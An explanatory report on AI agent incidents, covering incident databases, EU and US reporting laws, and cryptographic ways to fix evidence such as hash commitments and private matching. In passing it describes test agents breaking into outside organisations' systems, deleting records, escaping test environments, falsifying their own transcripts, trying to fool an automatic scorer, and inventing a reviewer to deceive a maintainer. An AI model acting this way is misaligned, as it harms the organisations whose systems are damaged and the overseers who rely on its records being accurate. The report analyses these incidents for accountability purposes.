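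A registry number means that a source made a claim and that the quotation supports the record, not that the claim is true. For example, a record that quoted Anthropic's July statement about its agent's beliefs would still be accurate after Anthropic had backed away from the statement. Outsiders also can't test most of these claims themselves, whereas they often can with a CVE record.

### Why none of this gives a failure rate

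Calculating how often agents cause damage requires the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a case. The two tests were too different for their rates to be compared. No public database counts the runs in which agents caused no damage, so none can be used to calculate such a rate.

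Incident databases also contain a biased selection of failures. Suppose two companies' agents each carry out a million tasks. The first company's agents cause 20 damaging events, and it publishes half of them. The second company's agents cause 60, and it publishes one in ten. A database would then have ten records for the first company and six for the second, so the more dangerous agents would look safer. Kumar and colleagues likewise argue that companies with well-established disclosure programmes become more visible because they report more.

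Incidents are also more likely to become public when the victim is well known and has the staff to investigate an intrusion, as Hugging Face did. The organisations in Anthropic's tests that had noticed nothing could not have told a journalist. If the conference organiser kept quiet and the reservation service blamed its own software, no database would record the 400 lost bookings. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries of some events elsewhere, so they probably missed incidents reported only by local newspapers in other languages.

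Databases count even well-known events differently. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face intrusion and four for Anthropic's incidents. The OECD has at least ten entries that cover the intrusion, but its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) groups three of Anthropic's victims together, and a later entry covers the same three again. A researcher comparing the two companies would reach opposite conclusions depending on which database they used. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because there is no agreement on where one incident ends and the next begins, or on how to count a failure that recurs.

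Aviation safety reports have had similar limits for decades. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system that merges multiple reports of the same event, and according to Kumar and colleagues, NASA states that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen. People still learn a great deal from them, because a single well-described failure can reveal a danger nobody had thought to look for.

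### A lasting reference

The AI Incident Database is most useful to someone who learns of an event late. Entry 1604 gives a reader in 2027 one number to quote, both companies' accounts and a chronology, while a web search might find only the mistaken first reports. The Partnership on AI explained the entry numbers in an early presentation of the database by comparing them to CVE numbers. Editors save the text of their sources, so a reader may also be able to see what a company wrote before it revised a page. This is less helpful when the editors save only part of a document, as they did with Anthropic's September assessment and the Swarm traces report.

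The database assigns its entry numbers too late for them to be used in private notices. Entry 1628 was created 12 days after Anthropic had written to the victims. If a coordinator issued an event number with the first private notice, the database could add that number to its entry once the event became public. Editors could then see at once that two differently worded announcements concerned the same 400 bookings.

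## Legal duties to report in the EU and the United States

If an operator does not disclose damage its agent caused and the victim never notices, no incident database will record it. Legislators can close this gap by requiring companies to report incidents to an authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many kinds of task. California passed its own law that September, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

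### Who must report, and how fast

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu and colleagues). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, the text does not make clear whether a company's loss of 400 hotel bookings would count as "serious harm to property".

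Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. They have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

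The general-purpose AI Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. As published in July 2025, it uses the same limits of two, ten and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day limit is the most relevant to agents that break into other companies' systems. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that a break-in that causes none of the four listed harms does not qualify.

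California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
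- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception counts even if it harms nobody, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

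New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but a shorter deadline. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred, even if they haven't formally decided that it has.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing automatically |
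| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Nothing automatically |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |

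Both states also require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states' reporting forms need to cover only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to cover who suffered damage, whether the developer has told the victims or what evidence exists. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. If Anthropic had filed its July account under such a rule, it could have left out the deleted records it disclosed in September. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's new office can require further information after an incident, so the state may improve on this.

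Members of the public can use the same forms, so a victim could file its own report. The two offices must review developers' reports, but they "may" choose whether to review the public's. For damage to outsiders, this priority should be reversed, because the victim often has better evidence of what it lost.

### The breached company's own duties

Privacy law puts a separate duty on the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as theft. The company responsible for the data must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned. A reservation service in the EU might therefore have to report the loss of 400 bookings even if somebody else's agent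 deleted them.

Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, larger companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

In the United States, every state has a law on notifying people about data breaches. These laws mostly concern the theft of sensitive details such as social security or bank account numbers, so a company would rarely have to notify people about deleted hotel bookings. Companies listed on the stock market must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

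All these deadlines depend on the victim knowing about the incident. Anthropic wrote to its victims on Monday 27 July. If the GDPR applied to one of them and it first learned of the incident from that notice, its deadline to report was Thursday 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account. The organisation that Anthropic had not yet reached had no deadline, because it was still unaware of the incident. None of the AI laws described above requires the operator to notify victims privately.

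### Applying the definitions to the summer's incidents

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest EU case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The best argument that it was a serious incident is probably that the agents took private data from a user's account, since EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Anthropic's agents also downloaded user records and deleted some, so the same argument could apply if the people or companies affected were in the EU.

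None of the summer's incidents came near California's thresholds for harm. Most damage to other people's systems falls far below the $1 billion threshold. If each of the 400 hotel bookings were worth $1,000, the loss would be $400,000, or 0.04% of the threshold. Losses from separate incidents can't be combined to reach it.

The remaining ground for reporting is deception of the developer. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their transcripts, and many had aimed to fool the automatic scorer. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If that argument failed, OpenAI would have had to report the deception, but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

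AISI's case also falls outside the definition, because the agent invented a reviewer to deceive an open-source maintainer and the definition covers only deception aimed at the model's developer. AISI was also only the operator, so neither US law nor Article 55 would oblige it to report. It still briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it stopped the tests, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

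| Case | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably, at least for the released model | Only if the agents' deception of OpenAI qualifies |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Arguable where agents took or deleted personal data; weaker for unreleased models | Probably not |
| AISI and the open-source project | No duty on AISI; a weak case against the models' developers, as AISI found no real-world harm | No |
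| The 400 hotel bookings | Only under privacy law, by the reservation service | No |

In the hotel case, the laboratory that developed the model might never hear of the deletion, and the organiser that ran the agent is not a developer. For ordinary agents, requiring operators to report would be more useful than placing a stricter duty on laboratories. The requirement could be limited to businesses and to cases where an agent has changed or taken someone else's data, so that a person whose agent sends a badly worded email doesn't have to report it to a regulator.

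Shorter deadlines would not have made much difference to when the public learned of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to the intrusion, sooner than any of these laws would have required a report. A deadline could have mattered earlier, when OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 10 July, one day before the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. A regulator could hardly have stopped the agents in a day, but having to write the report might have made OpenAI look harder at the tests, which it had resumed on 7 July.

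### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office had sent formal information requests to several developers of advanced models. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language Huxiu article by the legal commentator Zhang Ying, describes this as the first confirmed enforcement step.

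*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

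The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

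Any investigation will have to address the fact that the agents escaped during tests, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Zhang reaches a similar result from the Act's definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release. On this reading, the Act does not require a developer to report what an unreleased model does, however dangerous.

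The Commission can respond that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's research exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well.

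The Commission's argument is fairly strong for models already on sale but weak for a prototype that its developer never meant to release. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on such a prototype. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same break-in, but OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

Exempting research makes sense because a laboratory might otherwise have to notify the AI Office whenever a model misbehaved in a sealed environment, and the office would be overwhelmed by reports of harmless experiments. That reason no longer applies once an agent enters a system belonging to someone who never agreed to take part. The exemption should therefore cover only what happens inside the test environment, whether or not the model is on sale. California already comes closer to this because its definition of a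 frontier model includes unreleased models and its form includes a question about internal use, but its threshold for harm is a problem.

### Reporting when the duty is unclear

OpenAI has made different choices about reporting incidents near the EU threshold. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) found it hard to fit the takeover into the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights.

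OpenAI filed no formal report in a separate case involving RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article also noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. A regulator can't learn much from the number of reports it receives if the same company can reasonably file one for a little-used wiki and none for a software registry.

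The Code partly addresses this by covering near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis notes that signatories must consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and that a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. AISI's case could well count as a near miss. But a developer tracks near misses mainly for its own risk assessments, and does not have to file an incident report about each one.

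### Bills in Congress

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face incident showed that the United States needs better information-sharing requirements. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the same incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

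However, its reporting duty would not have covered the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, any model that sabotaged a shutdown order or concealed its abilities or actions from monitoring, and any event that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than California's. But the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and all three organisations' agents were taking part in structured tests. The draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew about any of the incidents, which may explain why the exception is so large.

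Victims could argue that an agent has left the test once it enters another company's servers, and the developer would reply that the event happened during the test. Congress could avoid this dispute by excluding only simulated harm, or harm to systems whose owners had agreed to take part. Other federal proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, will need the same distinction to cover incidents like these. None had become law by early December.

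### The fear of liability

A company may hesitate to report an incident if the report could become evidence against it. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position on its reporting template. Hennis thinks this means a company can survive making a report, though not without some harm to itself.

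This assurance is weaker than it may sound, because a developer that reports that its agent deleted 400 records has confirmed the fact a claimant would most need to prove, even though it has not admitted negligence. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users. But failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company has to weigh that fine against the chance of being found out, which is small when the victim has noticed nothing.

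New York's law gives private parties no new right to sue over a breach, and a large developer that reports an incident may still argue that someone else was responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw these provisions as an attempt to reduce the threat of liability. But the law preserves existing legal rights, so a victim could still sue for its losses on other grounds. The state can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

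Protecting the reporting company should not weaken the victim's claim. The organiser's prompt report to a regulator should not deprive the reservation service of compensation for its lost bookings. It would be better to stop claimants from using the report itself in court, but let them obtain the transcript and server logs on which it was based. The company could then write frankly without fearing that its report would be used against it there, and the victim could still prove what had happened.

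European victims may find it hard to claim compensation in any case, because the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The summer's incidents had revived the question of who should pay when an AI system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale. If victims are unlikely to be compensated, companies have less to fear from reporting, but the victims bear the cost.

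### What confidential reporting can achieve

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. METR and Redwood Research had to accept the dates that OpenAI chose for their review. The AI Office, by contrast, rejected the companies' voluntary documents as insufficient and asked for more. The AI Office can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information. A regulator could ask both OpenAI and Organization 1 for their records and compare them without making Organization 1's name public.

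The public may learn very little about these reports. When the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report on the wiki, it did not disclose when it had received the report or which article of the Act the report came under. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had reported "without undue delay", although Reuters had found that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

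California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report to the California office will have. It also says that SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation if they report a problem or take part in a government investigation. Irregular, which built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, is one such company. These companies are among the few outsiders who could tell a regulator that a developer's report was wrong.

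The annual summaries will not fill the gap. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must anonymise and combine information from different incidents. Because the definition is so narrow, the state may have only one or two incidents to combine. If newspapers have already covered one of two incidents, readers could identify the other by elimination. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, readers will learn almost nothing from the summary.

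The two states already have a better rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer that removes information must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and explain why. Regulators could treat incident reports similarly by publishing a short notice for each one.

The notice need not identify the victim. For the 400 bookings, it could give the dates on which the organiser discovered the deletion, told the reservation service and reported to the regulator. It could also state that the regulator had compared the organiser's transcript with the service's database, and that the two matched on the number of bookings deleted but differed on how many had been restored. Readers would then know that the regulator had made the comparison, though they would still have to trust its findings.

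## Hash commitments: fixing evidence in time without publishing it

A regulator may ask for an agent's transcript months after the agent caused damage, when the operator has had time to edit it. To make later edits detectable, the operator can publish a commitment beforehand, which is a short fingerprint of the transcript that doesn't reveal its content but won't match an edited version.

The fingerprint is a hash, like the file hashes that serve as indicators of compromise. A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, and the same file always produces the same string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover a file from its string or find two files that produce the same string.

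### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed flaws

Anthropic used commitments on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead printed 15 hashes, each computed from a report on a flaw or from code that demonstrated it. These flaws included some in web browsers, the Linux operating system and a phone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, so that anyone could recompute the hash.

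By 17 July, Anthropic had published none of the 15. That did not yet break its promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. But one flaw, in a cryptography library, had become public on the day Anthropic printed its hash. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity quotes a policy of generally waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. If the patch was released the day the flaw became public, that wait ended on 22 May.

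Anthropic started a much larger public ledger on 22 May, which listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document that gives the software project, the type of flaw, its location, a technical description, steps to reproduce it and early severity ratings. Until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a date. The ledger then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and publishes the original document, so readers can compute its hash and check it against the ledger. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that this period would fall from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, so readers should be able to check new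 entries sooner.

Anthropic has opened some of these commitments. In June, Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found 27 open and ten others still closed after their 90 days had run out. In September, he counted 202 fixed flaws from 113 projects (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He compared the ledger's totals and dates with other records, but no outsider appears to have published the result of recomputing the hashes.

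Among the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The sealed document preserves the ratings Anthropic held when it computed the hash, so Anthropic cannot quietly lower them after the maintainers disagree. An operator that sealed its first estimate of an agent's damage would likewise have to explain any later change.

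### Adding a random number

To commit to a document *m*, an operator picks a long random number *r* and publishes

c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. It keeps *r* and *m* secret. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute *c*.

The commitment hides *m* because a reader who sees only *c* would have to guess *r* as well as the document. It binds the operator because changing *m* would mean finding another document and *r* that give the same *c*. Carlini and colleagues explain both properties by the difficulty of working back from a hash to its file. Strictly, binding also requires that it be hard to find any two documents with the same hash, because the committer chooses both. For hashes as long as the 15 in April, finding such a match would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or some 160 million billion years at a billion attempts a second.

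If the rules do not fix the length of *r*, an operator could commit to a string ending in "1400 bookings" and later claim that the 1 was the last digit of *r*, which would reduce the reported number to 400.

Anthropic's ledger does not list a random number among the contents of its documents. That probably does little harm, because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word, but the facts in an event report are often much easier to guess.

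Suppose the organiser whose agent deleted 400 hotel bookings publishes a hash of the reservation service's domain name, to record which service the agent harmed without naming it. A reader could identify the service by hashing each name in a list of registered domains and looking for a match. There are several hundred million registered domains, so this takes about a second at a billion guesses per second. Hashing an IPv4 network address is hardly better, because trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses takes about four seconds at the same rate.

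Hashing the name as part of a longer document helps only if the rest of the document is unpredictable. If the organiser hashes a standard form and the reader is missing only the domain and the number of lost bookings, which is between 1 and 1,000, there are about 400 billion combinations. Trying them all takes less than seven minutes. If the form also contains a random 128-bit number, trying every value of that number would take about 10²² years, even for a reader who had already guessed the right domain.

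The random number *r* has to stay secret for as long as the name does, and the organiser must not lose it, because without it the organiser could not prove what it had committed to. The organiser could leave a copy with a coordinator or regulator, who could then open the commitment if the organiser went out of business or refused to.

### Sealing each item separately

The organiser should commit to each item in its file separately, with a different random number each time. If it made one commitment to the whole file, it could open that commitment only by revealing everything, including the guests' names. If it reused a random number, opening one item would give readers the number they need to start guessing the others.

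| Item | Who receives the document and its random number | When |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the damage | Everyone | With the final report |
| Dates of the private notices | Everyone | With the final report |
| Transcript | The regulator and an outside reviewer | When the investigation starts |
| Copy of the connector's server log | The outside reviewer | When the investigation starts |
| Reservation service's name | The regulator | On request |

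The organiser should publish a list of the committed items by type, so that readers can see what it has not yet revealed. Otherwise it could reveal only the items that favour it and let readers assume there were no others.

Transcripts need to be hashed in smaller parts, because a single hash of a full transcript cannot be used to check a redacted copy. If Anthropic had committed in July to the whole transcript of the PyPI incident, the public could not have checked the redacted version it released in September, since removing even one name changes the hash. Committing to each of the almost 1,900 actions separately would have let readers check every action released unredacted, while the redacted ones stayed hidden.

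It could have printed one hash instead of 1,900. An operator can hash the commitments in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value fixes all the entries. To check an entry, a reader needs the entry, its random number and the hash it is paired with at each level of the tree, which is at most 11 hashes for 1,900 entries.

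### Fixing the date and the number of versions

A published hash can prove only that the evidence existed by the date of publication. In the ledger's May version, Anthropic wrote that each flaw's "existence and commitment date can be proved". By November, Anthropic (2026) was warning that the "date committed" came from its own records and could be earlier than the date on which it computed or listed the hash. The newer wording is right, because a date that a company writes beside its own hash doesn't prove when it made the commitment.

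Copies kept by outsiders can establish a date. Garrity recorded 2,736 findings in the ledger on 8 September. By 2 November there were 7,349, and Anthropic's rules don't allow hashes to be removed, so Anthropic must have added at least 4,613 after his count. If any of those has a commitment date before his count, readers have only Anthropic's word for it. Garrity also found that the ledger's dates for revealing flaws differed from the days the flaws appeared there, because Anthropic updated it in bulk.

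A trusted timestamp gives better evidence. The operator sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the document. Anyone can later verify the signature. The service could be dishonest or lose control of its signing key, so an operator might use two unconnected services.

Timestamps don't stop an operator from preparing several versions. The organiser could write one account in which the agent deleted 400 bookings and another in which it deleted 40, obtain a valid timestamp for each, and reveal the more convenient one after learning what the reservation service could prove.

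A public append-only log makes this much harder. Anyone can read the log. The organisation running it can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without being noticed, and each new summary hash depends on everything before it. Web browsers rely on logs like this to detect fraudulent website certificates. Outsiders keep copies of the summary hashes and compare them, in case the organisation shows different histories to different readers.

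The log should file commitments under the event's number, and the first should count as the original. If the organiser committed to two different accounts of the event and later published only one, readers would see two entries and ask what the other account said. The organiser could still file the second commitment under a false name, but it could not then easily present that account as its official record.

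The organiser could still make corrections by adding a new commitment and a reason. Anthropic's ledger works in a similar way. When Anthropic edits a document, the new version gets a new hash and the old one remains, marked as withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,670 duplicates in November. But an entry withdrawn before Anthropic revealed the flaw shows only a hash and a date, so the public can count such changes but can't see what changed. A regulator should be able to open the withdrawn versions of an event report.

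Anthropic also publishes a hash of the whole dashboard with each update. Readers can use it to detect a later change to that update only if they saved the hash before the change, since Anthropic could replace the page and the hash together.

### Private matching

When OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence by hand in July 2026, one side had to show the other what it had found. Companies that don't trust each other may not want to do that, especially if the evidence includes a working credential or a server name that identifies a customer. Swapping plain hashes would not help, because each company could recover the other's network addresses from the hashes in seconds by guessing.

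Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, lets two parties find the indicators they share without showing each other the rest. In one common method, both sides turn each indicator into a number *x* using the same public rule. The operator raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, the victim raises its own to a secret power *b*, and they exchange the results. Each then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. Because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, an indicator that both sides hold becomes the same value on both lists.

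All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 23, the indicator is converted to the number 3, and the secret powers are 5 for the operator and 7 for the victim. The operator sends 3⁵, which leaves 13, and the victim sends 3⁷, which leaves 2. The operator then computes 2⁵, the victim computes 13⁷, and both get 9. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret, so real systems use numbers large enough to prevent that.

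In the hotel case, the connector could compare the agent's traces with the logs of ten other reservation services. A service with no match would reveal nothing about its customers except the length of its list. Any match would be only a lead, but the service would then know which records to examine.

The method has two practical weaknesses. Both sides must write indicators identically, since "Example.com" and "example.com" would not match unless the two sides had agreed to ignore capitals. A dishonest participant can also fill its list with guesses. If it entered all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, it would learn every such address on the other side's list. A coordinator could limit the length of each list and make both sides commit to their lists beforehand, so that the coordinator could inspect them if one side suspected cheating.

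### Proving a flaw without describing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives a typical statement about a computer program: "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output." The proof can keep the input secret. If the proof system is sound, no one can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

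*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applies these proofs to software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can publish the details, which attackers can then use, or tell only the maker, who may ignore the report. Cheesecloth takes a program whose code is public and a secret input that triggers a flaw. It translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, which sets one marker if the run is invalid and another if a flaw occurs. The finder then proves that some input leads to a valid run in which the flaw marker is set.

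Cuéllar and colleagues proved that old versions of three real programs contained known flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug that made the OpenSSL encryption software leak private data. For Heartbleed, they had to prove that the program actually leaked data, since ordinary checking tools often warn only that it might. Outsiders learn which program has a flaw and what general type of flaw it is, but not how to trigger it.

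The same idea works for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain and often hold money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how to prove that a secret series of transactions would drain a contract's funds, while publishing only fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after. The program and its starting state are already public, so a valid proof guarantees that the attack would work on the real contract.

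These proofs take a lot of effort and computing power. Programmers traditionally had to build a separate mathematical circuit by hand for each use, which was slow and error-prone. Cheesecloth automates much of this, but Cuéllar and colleagues still had to divide some programs manually. Their proofs also required the finder and the checker to exchange several rounds of messages. The checker has good reason to be convinced, but a recording of the exchange would not convince the public, because the two could have staged it.

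Proving what an AI model produced is even more expensive. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and later prove that a response came from it. This could help establish which agent caused an event, which a victim's server log often doesn't show. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times, so proving an agent run that used $100 of computing would cost about $7,000 to $9,500. An investigator might pay to prove a few disputed steps, such as the ones that deleted the bookings, but not every routine run.

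Mistakes in the proof software can also make a proof unreliable. In *00*, Nguyen (2022) found a coding error in one system that let an attacker forge a proof every checker would accept.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the wrong tool for most damage to other people's systems. The connector's software is private, so a researcher could not use Cheesecloth to prove that its tokens grant too much access. The reservation service could commit to its database at two o'clock and again after the deletion, then prove how many bookings were missing without showing any guest's name. The proof would be valid, but it would give 397 missing bookings instead of 400, the same error as comparing the two copies openly.

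### Countersignatures

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true or complete then. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was still asking the public to trust it about the flaws, and the hashes alone did not resolve that objection.

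An operator can also commit to a false record without knowing it is false. OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that outside reviewers studied, and a hash commitment would have preserved those entries just like the others.

A countersignature from the victim or the platform helps, as long as the signer checks its own evidence first. The organiser could give the connector the random number and its copy of the server log. The connector would recompute the commitment, compare the copy with its original log, and sign the commitment if both checks passed. If the organiser later produced a log with only 40 deletions, that log would contradict a record both companies had signed.

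The signer should state what they checked. "We received this file" is not evidence that the file is accurate. "This file matches our server log" supports the record of the delete requests, and "We lost these 400 bookings" supports the claim of damage.

An ordinary digital signature would reveal the victim's name, because readers verify a signature with a key that belongs to a known party. A coordinator could instead check the reservation service's signature privately and publish its own statement that the affected party had signed, along with any objection that party raised. Readers would have to trust the coordinator, but it has much less reason than the organiser to play down the damage.

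The best time for a platform to commit is before anyone knows about the event. The connector could commit to its server log every hour by posting a hash of it to a public log. When the organiser reported the deletion on Wednesday, the connector would already have fixed Tuesday's records without knowing that anyone would dispute them. It could still have failed to log some requests, or have lost control of its server before the hourly commitment. But neither company could rewrite the 400 delete requests afterwards to suit its account.

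## Proposed reporting channels for AI agents

Sealed and countersigned evidence helps only if somebody receives it and knows what to do with it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, governments and AI companies proposed forms and channels for reporting what agents do. Most rely on the organisation that ran the agent to make the report. They offer much less to a victim who doesn't know whose agent it was, as happened to Fedora, a free version of the Linux operating system, in May 2026.

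### Causes, and the records that reveal them

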